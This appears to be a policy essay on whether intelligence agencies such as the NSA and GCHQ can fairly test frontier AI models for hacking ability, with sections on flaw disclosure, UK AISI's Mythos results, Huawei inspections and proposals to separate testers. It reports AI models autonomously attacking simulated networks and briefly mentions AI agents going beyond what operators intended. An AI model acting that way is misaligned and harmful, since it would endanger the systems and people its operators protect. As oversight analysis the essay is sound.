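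An AI cyber evaluation could help show how likely others are to find a particular flaw. The NSA could give each new model the software that contains its kept flaws, without any hints, and see which ones the model finds. If a model that the public will soon be able to use finds the router flaw in an afternoon, the agency can hardly argue that nobody else will. This would be better evidence for the review board than an average from 2017. But an agency that used its kept flaws as test questions would have another reason to keep them, because a flaw is no longer a good test question once the maker publishes a patch.

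The larger difficulty may be the number of cases. In one month Microsoft fixed about 25 times as many flaws as the American government disclosed in all of fiscal 2023. If AI tests gave the NSA 500 new zero-days a year, the review board would have to decide on two every working day, each time guessing how much harm the flaw could do to places like hospitals and how much intelligence it could yield from targets like foreign ministries. The obvious solution is to disclose almost every flaw automatically and debate only the exceptions. Keeping every flaw secret until someone has time to review it would favour the offensive mission, even if nobody had decided to do so.

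Disclosing many flaws at once is also risky, because a patch shows attackers where the mistake was. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026, according to figures in IAPS. Many users can't install patches that quickly. In a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed patches at least once a month. A hospital that received 50 router updates at once might postpone them all, and criminals would then know 50 ways in. This risk is a reason to release patches in a sensible order and help hospitals install them, but it doesn't justify using the flaws for espionage in the meantime.

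### Who controls a flaw found with a borrowed model?

No one owns a software flaw, so what happens to it depends on who knows about it and who has promised to keep it secret. When the NSA tests an unreleased model on a router's software, the NSA, the model's developer and the router's maker all have an interest in the result. Of the three, only the router's maker can issue a patch, and it may not know about the test.

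The White House order doesn't mention flaws found during tests or the equities process. Its terms on use and nondisclosure could determine what happens to these flaws, but nobody has published them. The equities charter covers flaws of which the government "obtains knowledge", so on a plain reading it applies whether a person or a machine found the flaw. On that reading, the NSA would have to send the router flaw to the review board.

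The exception for agreements with private partners might change that. A developer that lends out an unreleased model wants to hide the model's abilities from competitors, and its lawyers might ask the government to treat everything the model produces, including the router flaw, as confidential. The NSA could then argue that its agreement with the developer exempts the flaw from review, even though the clause had nothing to do with routers and both sides had signed it in good faith. A sentence in the agreement excluding flaws in other companies' products from confidentiality would prevent this.

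A developer could also help defenders by lending the model on condition that anyone who uses it to find a flaw tells the product's maker within 90 days, a deadline many security researchers already use. The NSA would then have to disclose the router flaw or do without the model. A large developer with a model the agency badly wants might get it to accept this condition, but a small one probably wouldn't.

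Who learns about a flaw also depends on where the test takes place. If the NSA uses the developer's computers, the developer may have a record of what the model found and could warn the router's maker itself, unless it has agreed not to. If the NSA uses its own sealed network, only the agency would know. This better protects the secrets in the benchmark but puts the hospitals at greater risk, because the developer couldn't warn the router's maker.

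An agency is unlikely to have exclusive use of a flaw from a pre-release test for long, which is one advantage for the public. Within about a month, the developer's trusted partners may have the same model and could find the same flaw. If the router's maker is one of them, the NSA would gain little by keeping the flaw secret. If not, the flaw could stay unpatched until the general release, when criminals would get the model too.

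Moving the tests to a civilian body wouldn't by itself keep the flaws away from the NSA's hackers. The charter applies to every department, so it covers CAISI. If CAISI found the router flaw and followed the process, it would send a description to a secretariat run by the NSA, and the CIA and Cyber Command could argue for keeping it secret. CAISI would at least make the first recommendation, and it has no operation of its own to protect.

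### Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse

The flaws could also go to a clearinghouse under EO 14409. The order told the Treasury to consult the NSA, CISA and others, and to set up the clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators within 30 days. It was to prevent duplicate searches for flaws, confirm reported ones, decide which were most urgent, and help distribute patches. Participation is voluntary. At a Senate hearing the day after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner complained that voluntary participation put banks and national security at risk, and said he had seen a stronger draft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the only change had been to shorten the deadline from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

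The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on July 14, 12 days late. It said Gold Eagle had already begun to collect reports from several industries, check them and help get patches installed (Mondaq, *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, 2026). Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. The administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit in with CISA's existing programmes (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). By August, experts were calling the government's promises overblown, though some thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

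The dual mission also raises a question about data protection. Defenders need a list of confirmed, unpatched flaws in American software, but the same list would be useful to any foreign or American hacker. The NSA helped set up the clearinghouse, and the Pentagon takes part in it. If the router's maker reports its own flaw to Gold Eagle, it will want to know whether the NSA's hackers can see the report before the patch is ready. IAPS describes a Chinese system that few Western companies would like, in which newly discovered flaws go to the state, which then either reports them to the developers or keeps them for attack. EO 14409 does not set up such a system, and participation is voluntary, but companies may well stay away if nobody tells them who reads their reports.

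### Project Glasswing as a private equities process

Anthropic faced a similar decision in April, when it had to choose whom to tell about the flaws Mythos had found and who could use the model to look for more. It set up Project Glasswing, which let Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and others fix their products before similar models spread. The company also promised $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

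On ChinaTalk, which discloses that he advises Anthropic, Buchanan calls this one of the first attempts by a private company to create its own equities process, and an almost multinational one. The comparison is partly fair, because Anthropic knew about many flaws at once and had to decide whom to tell first. But an equities process exists to settle disputes between people who want to patch a flaw and people who want to exploit it. Anthropic says it aims to help defenders, so nobody there should be arguing to leave the hospitals' router unpatched in order to read a foreign ministry's messages.

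Anthropic has other interests, since it sells its models to some of the companies it chose. IAPS points out that the early participants were mostly large technology firms and did not seem to include big makers of industrial control equipment such as Siemens and Rockwell. It's hard to tell how much of this was favouritism and how much was a sensible decision to start with the software that most people use.

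Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, told ChinaTalk that a government equities process works well only when the software's maker fixes a flaw quickly after hearing about it. He praised Anthropic for promising to report after 90 days which flaws its partners had fixed. ODNI could not report this for the 39 flaws the government disclosed in 2023.

Schneier and Lie (2026) argue in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that a for-profit corporation in a democracy, however good its intentions, shouldn't choose by itself how much risk everyone else runs, or limit society's ability to decide about its own security. Their objection is strong, but handing the choice to the American government would mean relying on a board that meets in secret and includes the NSA. Glasswing doesn't replace that board either, because the NSA has used Mythos too. If NSA staff find the flaw in the router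 before Anthropic's partners do, the government's process will determine whether the hospitals get a patch.

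## Is GCHQ in the same position in Britain?

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests AI models, rather than the signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The institute neither breaks into foreign networks nor decides what a developer may release. But it gets help from GCHQ, largely through the NCSC, and GCHQ wants AI models for much the same reasons as the NSA. In a lecture in May 2026, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said the agency was "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations", according to LBC's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good*. Her examples were translation and searching large amounts of data. How far GCHQ could skew the institute's verdict depends on how much of the testing GCHQ handles.

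### A civilian tester

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute described itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It may since have changed ministries. The Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade jointly published the AI minister's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). All three departments are civilian.

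The government has always called the institute independent, but it mainly meant independent of the AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" but did not promise independence from the intelligence agencies. It said the institute would draw on the expertise of the defence and national security community, and that only governments could test for national security risks because the work requires very sensitive knowledge.

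A few months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was called until February 2025, set out its working rules. It would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. It would publish some results but restrict information related to national security. It would not call any model "safe", and it took no responsibility for developers' release decisions.

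A British verdict therefore has none of the official consequences of a designation under EO 14409, and GCHQ would gain less by distorting it. British verdicts still have influence, however. In September, Narayan (2026) cited the institute's hacking tests to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* as evidence of how fast models were improving.

### What GCHQ and the NCSC contribute

The institute's links to GCHQ go back to its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose advisory board Keast-Butler was appointed to by the UK government in September 2023. She was still one of the AI Security Institute's advisers in May 2024. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's Chief AI Officer, was the institute's interim director in June 2026. Henry de Zoete had the job by September, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The institute hires from the intelligence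 agencies as well as from universities and technology companies, as The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports.

When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it said the institute would build on the NCSC's expertise (ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*). The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that NCSC experts work closely with the institute to monitor developments and address cyber threats, and that the institute's findings feed into its dealings with "national security partners". The institute and the NCSC also wrote a joint article, which the institute introduced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, on how defenders can use AI to strengthen their systems, detect attacks and respond to them.

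These documents leave out most of what an outsider would need to know to judge GCHQ's influence.

| Contribution | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A former GCHQ official led the institute, and others came from the intelligence agencies | How many there are, and whether any are on loan and expect to go back |
| Test design | The institute says it built its own hacking tests | Whether anyone at GCHQ or the NCSC wrote or chose any of the tasks |
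| Threat knowledge | The NCSC works with the institute on cyber threats | What intelligence it passes on, and how this affects the verdicts |
| Review before publication | The institute restricts information related to national security | Who applies the restrictions, and whether GCHQ can insist on a change |

The last row matters most. An NCSC official who read a draft could reasonably ask the institute to leave out a method that criminals might copy. A GCHQ hacker who wanted to protect a way into a foreign ministry's computers might ask the institute to leave out the same method. Readers of the published version couldn't tell which request the institute had granted, or whether anyone had made one.

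Former employment is weaker evidence of influence. Beaumont brought experience that the institute would have struggled to find elsewhere, and a person who has left an agency no longer gains when its operations succeed. Someone on loan from GCHQ who hopes for promotion there has a greater conflict of interest.

Some critics object more to the UK institute's direction than to its staff. In 2025 the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* cited a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. According to Sims, the UK institute, GCHQ and the NCSC are also partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched with £8.22 million. Neither arrangement gives GCHQ a say in a verdict, but the more the UK institute's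 staff work on shared projects, the harder it becomes for them to reach verdicts that would annoy their partners.

### What the public could check about Mythos

On April 13, 2026, six days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI published the results of its tests on the model. No other government body outside the United States had received the model for safety testing. The main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

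The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos completed all 32 steps on one simulated network in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed to finish a second simulated network, built to resemble an industrial site, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the machinery. The institute cautioned that this failure was weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

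The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once somebody had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model. AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results:

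| Model | 32-step company network | Industrial network |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April report | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May report | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

The institute published the number of attempts, so readers can work out how uncertain the scores are. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. If the two Mythos versions' nine successes were distributed at random across their 20 attempts, the newer version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time, so the company network alone is weak evidence that the newer version was better. Results on the industrial network, which no model had completed before, make the case much stronger.

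The institute's published results also helped Epoch AI distinguish between two versions of Mythos. Epoch's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the people who argued Mythos was hardly better at hacking than GPT-5.5 had been looking at tests of an early version. The companies in Project Glasswing had received a much stronger one. If the institute's verdict on "Mythos" had been secret, officials could have ended up arguing about different models without noticing.

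The institute also published how much effort it put into the test, which is where bias would be hardest to detect. It gave each attempt a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and said that Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) reports the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that, if more tokens keep producing more exploits, a system's owner has to spend more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. The maker of the hospitals' router could use that conclusion when it sets its security budget.

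Outsiders can also check how officials use the results. Narayan told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The minister's figure was a fair summary of the institute's own estimate of 4.7 months. The institute also published that estimate's weaknesses. Only six tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and the times for well over half of all the tasks were estimates that nobody had checked by timing someone. Depending on which model was left out, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months.

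The institute has described the company network in a paper and given away the software it uses to run evaluations, but most outsiders couldn't repeat the tests because they had no access to Mythos. The April report would also have looked the same if the institute had dropped a task because it resembled one of GCHQ's own methods.

### Access to American models

The most visible threat to UK AISI's independence comes from the US government. In September Politico reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute already lacked access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had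 access to it.

In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. The institute's access depends on voluntary agreements. He said of how long it would last, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed", according to The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

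The news reports don't name the American reviewers. If the NSA is among them, an agency with a dual mission will influence when the British institute sees a model, even though GCHQ has no such power. The institute also has a reason to keep developers happy, much as a credit rating agency does. It hasn't seemed timid so far. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and Narayan's list of the summer's incidents, in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, included one that the institute had reported about itself.

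### Should the NCSC leave GCHQ?

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), UK AISI's closest partner on hacking, is part of GCHQ, which also carries out cyber attacks. People have argued about this arrangement since before the NCSC opened in 2016. George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced the centre at GCHQ in November 2015. Several bodies were giving advice on cyber security at the time, and companies didn't know which to call. The new centre absorbed GCHQ's own security arm, along with a Cabinet Office response team and some of the staff who advised operators of critical infrastructure.

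The government put the centre inside GCHQ because the skills and the secret intelligence were already there. An analyst who sees a foreign hacking group preparing an attack can ask a colleague at the centre to warn the target. Robert Hannigan, GCHQ's director when the centre opened, later defended the choice in a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. The case for keeping the centre there also includes Ian Levy's argument that a more distant NCSC would lose its influence over which flaws GCHQ keeps secret.

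Critics reply that people must trust a defender before they will take its advice. In January 2016 Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, examined a method for encrypting phone calls that GCHQ's security arm had designed and was promoting. A central server generated every user's private key, so whoever ran the server could decrypt all the calls, including old recordings. GCHQ rejected his criticism. The design has a legitimate use, since an employer such as a police force may need to review its staff's calls and would run the server itself. But it would probably have drawn less suspicion if it had come from a security agency with no interest in eavesdropping.

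The dispute returned in November 2018, when Levy and Crispin Robinson, a senior GCHQ codebreaker, proposed that companies let investigators read encrypted group chats by silently adding them as extra members. In May 2019, 47 companies, campaign groups and experts, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter against the idea. They argued that users would no longer be able to rely on the app to tell them who was in the conversation. To their credit, Levy and Robinson had published their proposal and invited criticism. Even so, Levy, the technical head of Britain's cyber defence authority, was helping to design a way around the protection that his own centre encouraged people to use.

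Foreign companies have a further reason for doubt, because the Snowden documents described how GCHQ had hacked Belgacom, the largest telephone company in Belgium, a British ally.

France and Germany keep their cyber defence agencies outside their intelligence services, so Britain could do the same. Being part of GCHQ gives the NCSC better information about attackers but weakens its claim to serve only defenders' interests. This conflict of interest is a smaller problem for AI models than it was for telephone encryption, because a separate institute judges the models and the NCSC contributes expertise. The problem would grow if the institute came to rely on the NCSC for tests that the institute's own staff could not check.

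### Inspecting Huawei's code

GCHQ has supervised a public evaluation of someone else's technology before. In 2005 the telephone company BT chose Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, as a supplier for its new network. Officials feared that Chinese spies might use the equipment. In response, Huawei opened what is now called the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Inspectors with British security clearance could examine the company's products and source code there. Huawei owned the centre and paid the inspectors.

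Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to employ the inspectors or at least supervise them more closely. After a review by the National Security Adviser, the inspectors stayed on Huawei's payroll, but GCHQ took a leading role in appointing the centre's managers. From 2014 an oversight board judged the centre's work. Its chairman was Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security and later the NCSC's first chief executive. His deputy was a Huawei executive, and the other members came from government departments and British telephone companies. Auditors from Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the inspectors.

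The board's first three annual reports, from 2015 to 2017, were reassuring. In 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks. Its 2019 report was harsher. The software in one product for mobile phone masts contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, the encryption library. Whenever somebody found a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei's engineers would have had to find and repair every affected copy. The board saw no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. It also reported that the NCSC did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects, which were the result of poor programming.

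The inspectors also had trouble confirming that the source code they read matched the program that telephone companies ran. To check, they needed to build the program from that code and get an identical copy, but Huawei's disorderly methods often prevented this. The early and late versions of Mythos raised a similar problem, because findings about one version of a model may not be true of the version people use.

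### Did publication keep GCHQ honest?

The Huawei board had several conflicts of interest. Huawei paid the inspectors, the telephone companies wanted cheap equipment, and the chairman's agency broke into networks abroad. Signals agencies also had an interest in Huawei's flaws. In 2014 newspapers published documents from Snowden in which the NSA described breaking into Huawei's systems, partly to learn how to exploit the equipment Huawei sold to the agency's targets.

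Because the reports were published, readers could compare one year's verdict with the next and notice if the board dropped a complaint. Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion on improving its engineering. Since the company sold similar equipment around the world, better code would have protected foreign ministries as well as British hospitals. GCHQ's hackers are very unlikely to have wanted foreign ministries to be harder to hack, so the reports are modest evidence that the defensive mission prevailed. They also show that an evaluator can describe serious faults in some detail without telling attackers how to break in.

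But the reports were a weak test of this conflict of interest, because saying that Huawei's code is poor doesn't reveal any particular flaw. The board did not list every flaw the inspectors had found and what had happened to each, so readers could not tell whether GCHQ had kept one back for its own use. To check, an outsider would have needed the records of the equities process.

The reports did not decide Huawei's future in Britain either. In January 2020, after two years of limited assurance, ministers still allowed the company a restricted role in 5G networks. They changed their minds in July, when the NCSC concluded that American sanctions on Huawei's supply of chips would make its equipment much harder to assess. Ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered telephone companies to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

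The comparison with AI models is limited because UK AISI has less time and access than Huawei's inspectors had. Those inspectors worked on the same family of products for a decade and could read the source code, whereas UK AISI published its first verdict on Mythos within a week of the announcement and had to infer the model's abilities from its behaviour. An annual report would also be too slow for AI models. Huawei accepted the inspections because it wanted to keep selling to British telephone companies, and the government could block it from doing so. American AI developers need no such permission to do business in Britain. A developer could exclude the institute from the next round of tests if it disliked a verdict or if the White House asked it to.

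## Which separations have been tried or proposed, and which would help?

Britain could keep its AI testers outside GCHQ fairly easily, because it was setting up a new institute. The United States gave the deciding role to the NSA, which already had both offensive and defensive missions. Most American proposals would therefore either divide the NSA or bring someone else into the testing.

### The 2013 plan to split the NSA

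In August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, President Obama appointed a panel of five, the President's Review Group, to review American surveillance. That December the group recommended dividing the NSA. Its defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, would become a separate agency in the Pentagon. Cyber Command would get its own commander, and the NSA would concentrate on foreign intelligence. The group thought a country starting from scratch would be unlikely to create the NSA as it then stood.

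Part of its reasoning was that an army that finds a flaw in its own radios can use its chain of command to secretly order every unit to fix them. Nobody can give thousands of hospitals a secret order, and a public warning about a flaw in their router will also reach the foreign ministry.

The group also noticed that the people in charge see more of what offence achieves than of what defence achieves. A successful break-in produces intelligence that senior officials read, whereas good defence mostly means that attacks don't happen. The same could be true of AI models. If a model helps the NSA's hackers get into a foreign ministry, their director will hear about it, but he will never hear about the attack on a hospital that a strict verdict on the model prevented.

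The President's Review Group accepted the main argument for keeping the missions together, that people learn to defend systems by breaking into them, but said attackers and defenders "could and must" keep working together after a split. It would have preferred to move the defenders to the Department of Homeland Security, but it expected Congress to resist taking them out of the defence budget. Its compromise would have left both agencies under the Secretary of Defense, who also had an interest in attack.

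The White House rejected a separate commander before it had formally received the report. Defense One's *White House Refuses to Split NSA, CYBERCOM* (2013) reports that the announcement came less than a day after officials leaked some of the group's advice. According to Federal News Network, a spokeswoman said that Cyber Command could respond faster by drawing fully on the NSA. She said separate leaders would need "elaborate procedures" to coordinate, and each organisation might duplicate the other's abilities. These are reasonable points about speed and cost, but they don't address the conflict-of-interest objection.

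The defensive arm stayed in the NSA too. But another of the group's ideas became law in 2014, so the Senate now has to confirm the NSA's director, as it did with General Rudd.

### The merger of 2016 and the new directorate of 2019

Admiral Michael Rogers, who became the NSA's director in 2014, moved in the opposite direction. In January 2016 he complained that the agency had built "walls of granite" between its two sides, Fortune (2016) reported. The following month NSA (2016) announced six new directorates, none with defence or security in its name, and promised that both missions would "remain unchanged". According to MeriTalk's *The Situation Report*, roughly 3,000 defensive staff were to join the intelligence-gathering staff in a single Directorate of Operations.

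Curtis Dukes, the last head of the old defensive arm, told reporters that "the mission will continue", according to CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*. Critics doubted it. Just Security's *When the NSA Merges Its Offense and Defense, Encryption Loses* asked how people could develop strong encryption standards inside an organisation that spends huge sums on breaking them. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The NSA is massively reorganizing itself. That’s going to hurt its credibility*, thought the merger made sense internally, because spying and protecting networks from it are similar work, but he expected it to reduce outsiders' trust in the agency.

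About three years later, the defensive mission got its own head again. On October 1, 2019, the NSA opened its Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger, who reported directly to the agency's director, according to the NSA. In *Strengthening the Front Line* (2019), the agency also promised to do more unclassified work with outsiders. However, it did not restore the separation between its offensive and defensive missions.

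The five mission centres planned in 2026 would again put the hackers and the defenders under different chiefs. Matishak reports that the agency wants to get intelligence to the battlefield faster, so neutrality doesn't seem to be the aim. Matishak also reports that the future of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was still unclear in September. According to Otto, Paul Nakasone, the former director who now sits on OpenAI's board, told a conference that success would depend on "how you implement the change".

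### Would separate commanders help?

In December 2016, at the end of his presidency, President Obama changed his mind about the shared commander and said that the NSA and Cyber Command should have separate leaders but keep sharing their capabilities (Edwards, 2016, *Obama Moves to End ‘Dual-Hat’ Leadership of Cybercom, NSA*). But Congress has barred any split until Cyber Command has its own command systems and can operate separately, according to MeriTalk.

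A small group led by Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, studied the question again for the Biden administration. Three sources told The Record that the group shared its findings with the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence but made no formal recommendation (*Review of NSA, Cyber Command leadership structure ends without official recommendation*). At Rudd's nomination hearing in January 2026, Senator Tommy Tuberville, a Republican, urged him to examine the question again.

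Separate commanders would help AI testing less than the long debate about them suggests. The NSA's director would no longer want the router left open for a military attack, but he would still want it left open for espionage. Splitting off the defensive arm would help more, but only if the president also moved the determination under EO 14409 to the new agency. The order names the NSA's director, who would otherwise make the determination with only an offensive mission and without the colleagues who now argue for defence.

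Either split would also lose expertise. According to figures Nakasone cited, half of the government's national security workforce was over 50 and 13.5% could retire immediately. Two agencies would have to recruit from the same small group of people.

### Germany and France

Germany made much the same split in 1991. Its Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, grew out of the cipher office of the foreign intelligence service, the BND. The government put the new agency under the interior ministry, and the BND continued to spy abroad. France created its cyber defence agency, ANSSI, in 2009 under an office that answers to the prime minister, while its foreign intelligence service belongs to the armed forces ministry.

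A German hospital with the faulty router can therefore report it to people who don't work for a foreign intelligence service. A French researcher who reports a flaw to ANSSI in good faith has some legal protection. The agency may keep the researcher's name secret and need not tell prosecutors.

But a defensive agency that is separate from the spy agencies can still work with other parts of government that want to break into computers. The BSI's parent ministry, for example, also oversees the federal police. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published internal papers about the BSI's work on software that the police wanted for hacking suspects' computers. The BSI had publicly denied such cooperation. Neither Germany nor France regularly publishes how many security flaws its spy agencies keep secret, so we can't tell whether manufacturers learn of flaws found by German or French agencies sooner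 than those found by the NSA.

### China's rule on reporting flaws

China has moved away from separation. Under a regulation that took effect in September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours, often before a patch exists. The ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and the national emergency response team. Researchers may not disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

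The Chinese government soon showed that it wanted to be told about security flaws. In November 2021 an Alibaba engineer reported Log4Shell, one of the worst security flaws of the decade, to the American foundation that maintained the affected software. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

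In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, traced how such reports can reach China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. That is plausible, but Microsoft could count only detected attacks, and the hackers might have improved for other reasons.

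### Does separation change what agencies do?

The NSA's history does not clearly show whether separating the two missions helps. The separation between offense and defense that Rogers complained about was in place when the agency supplied Dual EC, the random number generator with the suspected back door, and during most of the years it used EternalBlue. Richard George, who said he had wanted the generator, worked on the defensive side.

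In January 2020, after the merger, the agency publicly took credit for reporting the Windows certificate flaw. Neuberger's directorate had opened 15 weeks earlier, so giving the defenders their own chief may have helped. But the Snowden leaks and WannaCry had also embarrassed the agency by then, and we can't separate their effects from those of the reorganisation.

The best comparison is between two public lists of known flaws, an American one run by NIST, a civilian agency, and a Chinese one run by a body under the Ministry of State Security. Researchers at the American security company Recorded Future compared them in 2017. Flaws took an average of 13 days to appear on the Chinese list and 33 on the American one. But the Chinese list was often slower for the flaws most useful to attackers, including some that Chinese hackers were using. When the researchers checked again in 2018, someone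 had changed the original publication dates of 267 of the 268 flaws with the most suspicious delays.

Recorded Future sells intelligence about foreign hackers, and the CIA's venture fund was an early investor, so it had interests of its own. But anyone could compare the dates, and it's hard to think of an innocent reason for altering some of them. This is good evidence that an intelligence service can delay warnings when it controls the people who issue them. It doesn't show that moving the NSA's defenders elsewhere would change their decisions, since China's institutions differ from America's in many other ways.

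### The PATCH Act

A law could also change how an agency handles flaws without relocating its staff. On May 17, 2017, five days after WannaCry, members of both parties introduced the PATCH Act in the Senate and the House, which would have put the US equities process into law. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have chaired the review board, with permanent seats for the NSA, the CIA, the FBI, the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Commerce.

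The bill never came to a vote. Six months later the administration published its revised charter instead. In January 2018 the House passed a narrower bill to make Homeland Security report on how it disclosed flaws, but the Senate didn't pass it. Congress later required annual figures.

If the PATCH Act had passed, the presumption that agencies should disclose flaws would still have depended on policies written by a board with several intelligence officials on it. But a future administration would have needed Congress to abolish the board. A modern version could require agencies to send the board every flaw they use a borrowed AI model to find, whatever their agreement with the developer says, though this would not affect the verdict on the model itself.

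### Research centres as outside testers

In an October 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu proposed a way to separate the testing from the verdict. The testing would go to federally funded research and development centres, which universities or non-profit organisations run mainly for the government. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict work for private companies, so an AI developer couldn't threaten to take its business elsewhere.

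Treasury, the NSA and CISA would still build the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Pentagon would assign a centre, and the developer would give it the model directly. The centre would test the model on isolated computers, keep full logs, and report that the model exceeded the threshold, did not exceed it, or was "undetermined". The NSA's director would then decide.

The centres might run 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. The version of the memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) puts the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards. After the first year, each evaluation would cost between about $700,000 and $3.3 million. The centres would need the equivalent of 38 to 58 full-time staff, less than 1% of the staff Congress allows the Pentagon's centres. Liu calls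 these figures rough because the Pentagon doesn't publish the information needed for a better estimate.

Her model is FedRAMP, the programme that checks whether cloud services are safe enough for federal agencies. Outside assessors examine a service, and a government official decides whether to accept the risk. But cloud companies pay their own assessors, which gives the assessors the same conflict of interest as credit raters. Liu's plan avoids this because the government would pay the assessors.

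The plan would mainly protect the effort that goes into a test. A centre has less reason than the NSA to stop after one attempt per task, and its logs would show if it did. Anyone who later dropped ten tasks would have to explain why the centre's records contained 40. The plan would do little to protect the threshold, because the director would keep his role in setting it and could still raise it after reading the centre's report. He could also interpret "undetermined" however he liked.

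Liu prefers the research centres to CAISI because CAISI is small and isn't a national security agency. The first reason is weak, since her plan also needs new money, with a first-year budget three to seven and a half times what CAISI receives now. The second is a judgment about what the administration would accept, and she may well be right.

### Who sponsors the research centres?

The memo names four centres and presents their existing ties to the agencies behind EO 14409 as an advantage, but those ties are the main weakness in the centres' neutrality. Each centre has a government sponsor that provides much of its work and decides whether to renew its contract.

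| Centre | Who runs it | Main sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Communications and Computing | Institute for Defense Analyses | NSA |
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Pentagon's research and engineering office |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Pentagon's research and engineering office |
| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University | Pentagon's research and engineering office |

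The NSA sponsors the first, whose mathematicians have worked on codes for the agency for decades. They would be excellent testers, but the agency could hardly call them outsiders. The other three depend mainly on the office of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, but can also take work from other parts of the government, including the intelligence agencies.

Liu acknowledges that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" and that the Government Accountability Office has criticised non-competitive contracts and weak oversight of such centres, but she thinks these problems have little bearing on the quality of their work. That may be true when a centre is working on a radar, but it is less reassuring when the centre has to reach a verdict that its sponsor cares about.

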